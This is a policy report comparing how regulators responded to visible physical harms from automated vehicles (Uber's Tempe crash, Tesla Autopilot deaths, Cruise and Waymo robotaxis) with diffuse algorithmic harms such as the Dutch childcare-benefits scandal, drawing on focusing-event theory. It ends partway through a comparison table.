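# Why visible physical AI harms move policy more than diffuse algorithmic harms

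## What counts as a visible harm, a diffuse harm and a policy response

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, six days after three of them drove into a closed stretch of Route 101. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk-prediction system, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud for years before journalists exposed the practice in 2018.

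Contrasts like this underlie the common claim in technology policy that governments respond faster or more strongly to visible physical harms than to diffuse harms of equal or greater size. This claim can be called the salience asymmetry, where salience means how readily a harm comes to the attention of the public and officials. The two cases fit the claim less neatly than they seem to, because the DMV acted within a week on a physical harm that had not happened. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", but Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes Waymo as saying that the Route 101 episode involved no injuries or collisions.

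### Physical or not, visible or not

Physical harm means death, bodily injury or damage to property. Loss of money, rights, reputation or opportunity is non-physical, however severe. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is a physical harm under this definition, even though the software produced only text.

A harm is visible when one moment or one identifiable victim is enough to show outsiders what went wrong. An identifiable victim is a person the public knows by name, face or story rather than as a statistic. A harm is diffuse when it falls on so many people, or over so long a time, that no single moment or victim shows its size. Many of the diffuse cases involve automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, whether or not it uses machine learning.

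A tangible harm can be both non-physical and diffuse. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives injury and physical damage as its examples of easily observable harm, and psychological harm and damage to a company's reputation as examples of harm that is not directly observable. But in its account of the Dutch scandal, CSET classes the families' debts as a tangible harm. It classes the model's use of a second nationality as a risk factor as intangible. The debts are financial rather than physical, and they are diffuse because thousands of households carry them separately.

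Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of case.

| | Visible | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A robotaxi crash that injures a pedestrian | Deaths in cars running driver-assistance software, spread over years |
| Non-physical | Exam grades issued to a whole year group on one day | Wrongful fraud debts |

The robotaxi example is the 2023 crash involving Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company. InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars, reported that the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless operations after an incident on 2 October that put a woman in hospital. The DMV also said that Cruise had not at first disclosed all its video of the crash. So even in the plainest case of physical harm, the injury alone may not explain the suspension.

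Deaths involving driver assistance, where software steers and brakes but a human must supervise, happen one at a time and in different places. People nearby see each death, but the total is visible only to someone who compiles it. One official action in this area was based on marketing rather than on the deaths. According to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the agency found in December 2025 that Tesla had broken state law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. Tesla avoided a suspension of its dealer and manufacturer licences by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing.

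In August 2020, school-leavers across England received exam grades that a statistical model had helped to set. The grades caused no physical injury, but the harm was visible because everyone concerned learned of them on the same morning.

This arrangement makes the salience asymmetry testable. If bodily injury is what moves governments, the physical cases should draw the faster response in both columns. If suddenness and shared knowledge move them instead, the exam grades should draw a faster response than the driver-assistance deaths, even though only the deaths are physical harms.

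Physical harm, however, usually falls under an existing agency. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) notes that system safety engineers have for decades understood their job as reducing the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level. The paper proposes adding psychological harm to that job but leaving out systemic harm, because current safety methods cannot handle it. Regulators of cars, aircraft and chemical plants work in the same tradition. A quick response to a crash may therefore reflect powers the regulator already had more than how strongly people felt.

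### Focusing events and slow violence

Political scientists have a theory of visible harms. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience that brings a problem to the attention of people in government. Thomas Birkland, a scholar of disaster policy, narrowed the term in 1997 and argued in a later workshop paper that Kingdon's version had been too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, quotes in full his 1997 definition, which has five conditions.

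- The event is sudden. An earthquake or a plane crash happens with no warning, and a hurricane gives a few days.
- It is relatively rare.
- People can reasonably call it "harmful or revealing the possibility of future harms". A near miss qualifies, and so would three empty taxis in a construction zone.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on "a definable geographical area or community of interest". The victims need not live near one another; a year group of exam candidates would do.
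- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously". Officials have no head start in which to manage the news.

Birkland called such an occurrence a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will attract.

People who expect crashes to move policy often have something like this theory in mind, but its conditions concern timing, concentration and shared knowledge, not bodily injury. Researchers have applied it mostly to floods, wildfires, hurricanes, earthquakes and aviation security, where suddenness and physical damage occur together, so their work cannot show which of the two mattered.

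Sudden, visible harms have a mixed record of changing policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States seldom change the law, even though they are sudden and physical and have identifiable victims. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to how bitterly divided the policy area already is, with each side filling the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's. They also cite research finding that repeated experience of the same problem opens the way to new policy, but single events tend not to.

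DeLeo and colleagues judged that COVID-19 failed most of the definition of a focusing event. It was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, had no geographical boundary, and was familiar to officials before the general public took notice. Yet it had a larger effect on both *New York Times* coverage and entries in the Congressional Record than any other disease outbreak they examined, back to 1995, and Congress enacted eleven laws about it between March and August 2020. A more recent article, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, calls the pandemic a prime example of a focusing event. The disagreement is largely about where to draw the boundary of the term. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that statistics and events lie on a continuum. When cases accumulate fast enough, the public stops following individual counts and begins to treat the whole as one event, with milestones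 such as the hundred-thousandth death. A diffuse harm can therefore become visible if somebody is counting the cases and the count rises quickly.

In his 2011 book *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, the literary scholar Rob Nixon described the opposite of a focusing event. Slow violence is destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, dispersed across time and place, so that people often do not regard it as violence. It lacks the suddenness, rarity and concentration that Birkland requires of a focusing event. Those who suffer it may know of it long before officials or newspapers do. Nixon's subjects include toxic pollution, deforestation and the radioactive aftermath of wars, most of which kill or sicken people. Slow violence is therefore mostly physical harm that belongs in the diffuse column, and the neglect Nixon describes is evidence that bodily injury does not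 by itself attract attention.

### Incidents in the history of technology regulation

*Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) reviews the literature on how accidents shaped the rules for several older technologies. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 killed 167 people. Afterwards, the British government moved responsibility for offshore safety from its Department of Energy, which also oversaw production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Operators had to produce a safety case based on risk analysis for every offshore installation. The release of dioxin at Seveso in northern Italy in 1976 gave the decisive push for the European directive on dangerous substances named after the town.

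These are classic focusing events. Two of Lupo's other examples are slower. In 2008, the International Civil Aviation Organization introduced a language-proficiency programme for pilots and air traffic controllers on the basis of seven accidents between 1976 and 2001 that killed 1,460 people. Each accident was highly visible, yet the rule came more than thirty years after the earliest of them. In the case of cars, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads by 1966, and that toll, rather than any single crash, helped change how regulators thought about safety. They had concentrated on better roads, driver education and traffic law. They now accepted that some crashes would happen anyway and expected manufacturers to protect the people inside with seat belts and later airbags, which moved part of the responsibility from drivers to carmakers.

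Lupo's study is a literature review, not a statistical test. It starts with technologies that governments regulated and looks back for accidents, so it cannot show how many comparable accidents led to no regulation. Its material on AI is also evidence against the claim that visible physical harms move policy more than diffuse ones. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act listed systems that decide eligibility for public benefits, assess students or score creditworthiness as high-risk. It did not list self-driving cars, although autonomous vehicles were among the technologies most often involved in the cases of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by a non-profit. Separate European vehicle-approval law already covered cars, so leaving them out does not mean that lawmakers were indifferent to crashes. Still, the list shows that lawmakers were willing to address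 non-physical harms without waiting for a disaster. Lupo thinks publicity plausibly influenced some entries, such as criminal risk assessment, after the controversy over racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the chance of reoffending. He adds that his study cannot measure how far incidents shaped the Commission's choices.

### Four yardsticks for a response

A policy response can be anything from a minister's expression of concern to an act of parliament. The useful distinction is between binding responses, which are legal acts that constrain someone (a permit suspension, a recall, a judgment, a statute), and non-binding ones, such as hearings, inquiries and promises. This report then uses four measures to compare different cases.

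1. Speed is the number of days from public exposure of the harm to the first binding response. The answer depends on where the clock starts. Waymo's freeway ban took six days from the Route 101 incursion. But Potter notes that the company had already paused freeway rides in May 2026 over the same trouble with construction zones, and counting from there gives about half a year. For diffuse harms the clock hides something worse, since it starts only at exposure and leaves out the years in which people were being harmed and nobody outside knew.
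2. Strength concerns what the act obliges someone to do, and how many it binds. A condition on one company's permit is weaker than a rule for an industry.
3. Duration is how long the constraint stays in force. Regulators can lift a suspension once a company files a satisfactory plan; a statute usually outlasts the people who passed it.
4. Fit is whether the response was in proportion to the harm. It can fail in either direction, by overreaction as well as neglect. It is also the roughest of the four, because there is no agreed rate of exchange between one death and ten thousand wrongful debts.

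A policy response can be fast without being deep. An agency that already issues permits can alter one in days, but only within its existing powers, and the change usually affects one firm. Compensation takes longer because someone must find the victims and work out what each is owed. Legislation takes longer still. Both may have to wait years for attribution, which means tracing a harm to the system and the organisation that caused it.

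Laws passed in haste can also be shallow. DeLeo and colleagues warn that passing a law after a disaster doesn't prove that a government has learned anything, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. They found this in most of the American COVID-19 statutes, which dealt with the current emergency and did little to prevent another. Avian influenza, by contrast, built up slowly over several years, and American policymakers used the time to revisit how they organised for health emergencies and who was liable for vaccines. The salience asymmetry predicts a "faster or stronger" response to visible harms, but speed and strength need to be assessed separately because crashes might prompt a response that is faster but weaker.

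### The cases nobody noticed

Any set of well-known cases is a biased sample. The Dutch families are in the record because journalists eventually found them. Similar systems that nobody has exposed have drawn no response, and including them would make the asymmetry look larger. But minor crashes after which no agency acted are also missing, and counting them would make physical harm look less likely to prompt a policy response.

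Incident databases reduce this problem but do not remove it. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) draws on the AI Incident Database, which had collected more than 1,200 incidents since its launch in November 2020. Hoffmann warns that because the database depends on journalism, it over-represents incidents that grab attention or bear on a current debate. She suspects that it under-represents what she calls integration harm, which results from the setting in which a system is deployed rather than from malfunction or malice. The number of entries also does not measure the amount of harm, because some entries combine many related cases. A scandal with thousands of victims can therefore count as one entry, the same as a single collision.

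Some harms never become incidents. Hoffmann's examples are AI's energy use, the effect on education when students rely on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. None of these harms has a date from which to measure how long a policy response takes.

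## One death in Tempe and a decade of Tesla crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo had Uber's experimental self-driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel in case the system failed. Five days later, Walter Huang died in Mountain View, California, when his Tesla drove into a highway barrier. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that any Tesla customer could use on public roads without a permit.

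Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. Tesla's recall to change how Autopilot keeps drivers attentive came in December 2023, more than seven years after the first American death involving the system. In both cases identifiable people died suddenly and physically, so bodily injury cannot explain the difference in speed.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was going 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then detected her too. The sequence below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

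| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
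| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along it. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Each time it reclassified Herzberg as she walked across the road, it treated her as a new object with no record of movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

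With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the car's software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software switched to its emergency routine. Uber had programmed that routine to delay braking for one second, a feature it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay was supposed to give the system time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but no alert told the driver that it had begun. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether, and by then it could not. With 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and started to slow gently, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

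The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's setup disabled it whenever the self-driving system was running, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her walk, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

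The remaining safeguard was the driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving that night. She looked down again six seconds before the crash, looked up with about one second left, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the previous autumn. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely checked the footage.

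### Eight days, then five years

Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the crash. On 26 March Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, told the state's transport department to suspend the company's permission to test. This first binding response came quickly, but it applied only to Uber, which had already stopped. Arizona did not require developers to apply before testing a car with a person inside, and twenty months later the NTSB noted that the state still had no such application process.

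Uber itself made the deeper changes. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it ran its cars only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, dropped action suppression and had its software keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. The Nation Thailand reported that at a November 2019 hearing, the NTSB praised Uber for its transparency and new safety checks. According to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*, Uber also reportedly avoided a civil trial by settling a lawsuit with Herzberg's family.

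Prosecutors took much longer. In March 2019 the county attorney handling the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the driver, whom Uber had left alone in the car, for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, the only criminal penalty in the case.

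The NTSB issued six recommendations:

- It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to make developers submit a safety self-assessment before testing, and to evaluate what they submitted.
- It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing risk, and to have experts review it before granting a permit.
- It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same.
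- It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

At most two of the six recommendations have been carried out. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* marks the one to the administrators as closed in December 2020 and the one to Uber as closed in April 2024, by which time another developer had bought Uber's self-driving division. NHTSA still lists the two it received as open. A closed recommendation has not necessarily been carried out. In a 2026 letter, the NTSB closed an older recommendation on crash data as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded".

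The self-assessments therefore remained voluntary. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, senators noted at a November 2019 hearing that only 17 of nearly 80 developers testing on public roads had filed one.

### The bills that stalled

Congress was already considering bills on self-driving cars when Herzberg died. The House of Representatives had passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, a month later. Both bills would have stopped states from setting their own design and performance rules for self-driving cars. They would also have let manufacturers put many more cars on the road that did not meet existing federal standards, such as standards that assume a car has a steering wheel.

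Several Democratic senators had objected before the crash that the Senate bill did too little for safety. The crash strengthened their case, though no one can know whether the bill would have passed otherwise. The full Senate never voted on it, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

This result fits awkwardly with the salience asymmetry. A highly visible death may have helped block bills that were mostly permissive. But the bills would also have required developers to file safety reports with NHTSA, which is close to what the NTSB asked for ten months after they lapsed. Congress had still not settled the matter by July 2025. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Souweidane, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, set out options ranging from new testing and reporting rules to leaving things as they were or reducing federal requirements.

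### An agency that advises and an agency that can order

The NTSB is independent, but in exchange it has no power to compel anyone to act. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It does not assign legal fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. It also does not have to weigh the costs of a recommendation against the benefits, whereas a federal agency must do so before issuing a safety regulation. The Eno Center for Transportation gave this difference as the reason many of the NTSB's recommendations are refused.

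NHTSA sets minimum standards for new vehicles, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. But American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a company can release a driver-assistance feature without asking NHTSA first. If the feature breaks no existing standard, the agency must show that it is a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety before it can order a recall. The agency usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, then does a longer engineering analysis, and then presses the manufacturer to recall the cars voluntarily. It rarely issues a formal order, which the manufacturer can challenge in court.

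The NTSB found that neither driver-assistance systems nor the technology for monitoring their drivers had to meet any performance standard. In March 2020 it asked NHTSA to develop a standard for driver monitoring and make the technology compulsory, and NHTSA lists those requests as open too.

States regulate how people use vehicles on the road. Arizona could suspend Uber's tests because Uber was running them with the state's consent. California later had similar leverage over Cruise and Waymo through their permits, but no one needed a state permit to switch on Autopilot.

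### From the first Autopilot death to the recall

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front. The company's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles turns and junctions.

Joshua Brown was the first person known to have died in the United States while driving a Tesla on Autopilot. In May 2016, his Model S drove into the side of a truck trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect or seeking a recall. It stressed that Autopilot needed the driver's full attention. It also reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40 percent after the company added automatic steering, but researchers who later obtained the data found that most of the cars lacked the mileage records needed to support that figure.

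The NTSB instead concluded from the same crash that if drivers predictably stop paying attention, the manufacturer should design for it. In 2017 the board recommended that carmakers keep their systems from working on roads the systems were not designed for, and find a better way to check on drivers than sensing hands on the wheel. After investigating Huang's death, it asked NHTSA in 2020 to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits posed an unreasonable risk.

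NHTSA opened its second major investigation in August 2021, prompted by eleven crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had run into scenes where emergency vehicles were parked. The agency moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022, but the same kind of crash kept happening. At about four in the morning on 18 February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was driving his Model S on a California freeway with Autopilot on when it hit a fire engine parked across the road to deal with an earlier accident. The car was going about 70 mph. He died, and his brother was badly hurt. The details come from the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

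In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall two million vehicles and install new safeguards (Shepardson, 2026). The recall covered nearly every Tesla on American roads, so it reached much further than Arizona's action against Uber, but it was also much milder. Tesla added warnings and checks on the driver through a software update, and owners could keep using Autopilot.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had identified 467 crashes, at least 13 of them fatal, and concluded that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently contributed to those deaths. The same day, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. In October 2025 it began investigating FSD over reports that cars using it had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

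### A jury in Miami

A jury made the strongest finding against Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury could divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer, which a recall decision does not do. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and in 2023 a California jury had cleared Tesla in a case over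 a different Autopilot death.

In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July, as 快科技 reported, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia sided with Tesla, asking the appeal court to throw out the verdict or else cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation. A Florida Senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems had stalled in committee in March.

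Tesla has settled other cases before trial. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023. The Mendoza settlement followed in September and is confidential. The judge in that case had already found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go forward, according to IT之家. Settlements compensate families, but they keep evidence out of open court and leave no judgment that other manufacturers must take into account.

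### Counting the crashes

Before 2021, NHTSA had no systematic way to know how often driver assistance was on when a car crashed. It relied on complaints, police reports and the news. In June 2021 it issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been in use within 30 seconds of impact. They had one day to report the most serious ones.

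In roughly the first ten months of the order, carmakers reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. The raw comparison is unfair to Tesla because its cars transmit crash data automatically, while many rivals learn of a crash only if someone tells them. The order gave NHTSA a running count of crashes that had previously come to light one at a time.

In June 2025 NHTSA loosened the order, giving companies five days to report a serious crash and no longer requiring them to report a driver-assistance crash whose only serious consequence was a vehicle needing a tow. The agency has since proposed extending the order with further changes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory incident reporting "essential to the agency's safety mandate".

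The order also lets companies ask NHTSA to withhold information as confidential, and two deaths in October 2025 show how much this can keep from the public. On 6 October, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck, and the Tesla's driver died. On 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, where a pickup hit it from behind and killed its driver.

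The public learned of the connection almost a year later, on 31 August 2026, when *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026) matched the Florida crash to a Tesla filing that confirmed driver assistance was on. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) did the same for the Arizona crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported on 2 September that Tesla had blacked out the crash description, the software version and the operating area in both filings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the filings why either car stopped or whether it was running Autopilot or FSD.

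In September, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported the death of 82-year-old Stephen Field in New Jersey. The death of Phillip Eastman, a school board member, followed in October (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes. The Dutch vehicle regulator had approved the supervised version of FSD in April and, according to Popa, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

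Anyone who read the local news could identify these victims. But the public learned of the software's involvement later than each death, and from a different source. That falls well short of Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn of a focusing event at about the same time.

### Whose driver was it?

People readily blame the human driver for a crash, and sometimes they are right. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. NHTSA announced an investigation three days later, adding to the nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes it had opened since 2016, according to *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026). Within a month the NTSB had established that the driver overrode Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full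 Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) and *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (AP, 2026). If a regulator had restricted FSD in the first week because of this crash, it would have been mistaken about the cause.

Cases are harder when the driver did fail, but the system made that failure likely. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said in March 2026 that "humans are poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks", as Shepardson reported. On this view, the design is partly responsible for the driver's distraction, and blaming the driver leaves the design unchanged.

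A distracted driver was also the probable cause in Tempe, but Arizona still acted within days. One difference is that Uber employed its driver. The company had trained her, put her on the shift alone and failed to check on her, so her mistake was also Uber's. Tesla's drivers are customers who have agreed to pay attention. Another difference is that Arizona could withdraw Uber's permission to test, while NHTSA had to build a case that Tesla's system was defective. This second difference probably matters more, because it also explains why the Benavides crash brought no comparable action in 2019, even though it killed a bystander, as the Tempe crash did.

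Tesla deaths also occurred one at a time over ten years, in a country with tens of thousands of road deaths annually, which made a quick response less likely. NHTSA opened its 2021 investigation after eleven crashes had involved parked emergency vehicles. This shared feature made scattered accidents recognisable as a single problem.

NHTSA's slow response was not necessarily a mistake. A count of deaths cannot show whether driver assistance is more dangerous than ordinary driving without data on how many miles people drive with it, on which roads and in what conditions. The Congressional Research Service found no consensus on the safety benefits of automated vehicle technologies, or even on the criteria for evaluating them. But NHTSA could have asked for better data after the Williston crash in 2016, and it did not issue the reporting order until five years later.

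## Cruise and Waymo robotaxis

A driverless-taxi company in California needs one permit from the DMV to run cars with no driver and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the DMV can suspend a permit immediately, with no set end date, when it sees an unreasonable risk to public safety. It suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 and restricted Waymo's in November 2026. Because the DMV acted both times, these cases allow a fairer comparison than Tempe and Tesla.

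### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets, and she fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes this sequence. The robotaxi's software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the lane after one. In November, the company recalled 950 cars to change this.

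Cruise briefed the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the day after the crash. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked for the rest of the footage, which it received on 13 October. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

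Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media. Contrary to the DMV's account, the firm concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video in its 3 October briefings, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly in three of them. Jalopnik's *GM's Cruise Didn't Admit To Pedestrian Crash* reported that more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. The employees at the briefings did not point it out, preferring to let the "video speak for itself", according to the firm's report, quoted in Fortune (2024).

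Quinn Emanuel blamed this silence on Cruise's fixation with the other driver. Cruise wanted to correct early news stories suggesting that its robotaxi had caused the original collision. It showed journalists an incomplete video and did not update its press statement after learning of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" by senior staff, but found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Cruise paid for the review, so the finding on intent deserves some caution.

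In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The company agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors, which lets a defendant avoid trial by meeting set conditions. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for leaving out details of the crash, according to KSFO, a San Francisco radio station. The CPUC approved a further penalty of $112,500. Together these penalties come to about $2.1 million, all of it for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them, not for running over or dragging the woman.

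The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Within days the company had stopped its driverless cars across the country, Fortune (2023) reported, only two months after the CPUC had voted 3 to 1 to let it charge fares for driverless rides in San Francisco. Its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise lost more than a year of progress and much of its leadership because of the crash. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM made this commercial decision without a regulator's order, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

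### How much the concealment mattered

The DMV gave two reasons for suspending Cruise's deployment permit. It said the cars were unsafe, because a car that pulls over with a person underneath may not be able to respond safely to a crash involving a pedestrian. It also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The order does not indicate whether either reason alone would have led to a suspension.

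By 3 October the DMV knew that a robotaxi had run over a woman, but it did not act against Cruise's permits until eleven days after it received the full video. So the collision alone was not enough to make the DMV act, at least not that quickly. The DMV learned from the video both that the car had dragged her and that Cruise had not mentioned it, so the timing does not show how much each discovery mattered.

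The concealment probably explains why the suspension was so broad. A company can use a recall to fix how its cars behave after a crash, as Cruise did in November. Distrust is harder to fix, because the DMV relies on companies for the video and data it uses to judge their cars. The department wrote in its order that Cruise's omission hindered its ability to evaluate the vehicles. Still, the omission mattered so much because of what it hid, and Cruise would be unlikely to have lost its permits for failing to mention a harmless manoeuvre.

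A later crash gives a partial comparison. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and reported that the injuries were minor. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, but Waymo kept running its service, and in August the CPUC approved a wider service area in Los Angeles. One would expect this outcome if disclosure matters, but the child's injuries were also much less serious and the car did not drag anyone.

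### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 several of its cars drove into active construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars and told NHTSA that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. Freeway rides resumed on 29 July, after Waymo updated its software (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 14 August the CPUC approved the company's plan to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and start service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

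On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo came up behind Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which police hold back traffic by driving slowly in front of it. The Waymo tried to pass them, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter noted that video of this spread widely.

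The DMV's order of 11 November bars Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working as an "imminent hazard." To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has given no date for a decision.

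Waymo stressed that its cars had hit nothing on Route 101, but it also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
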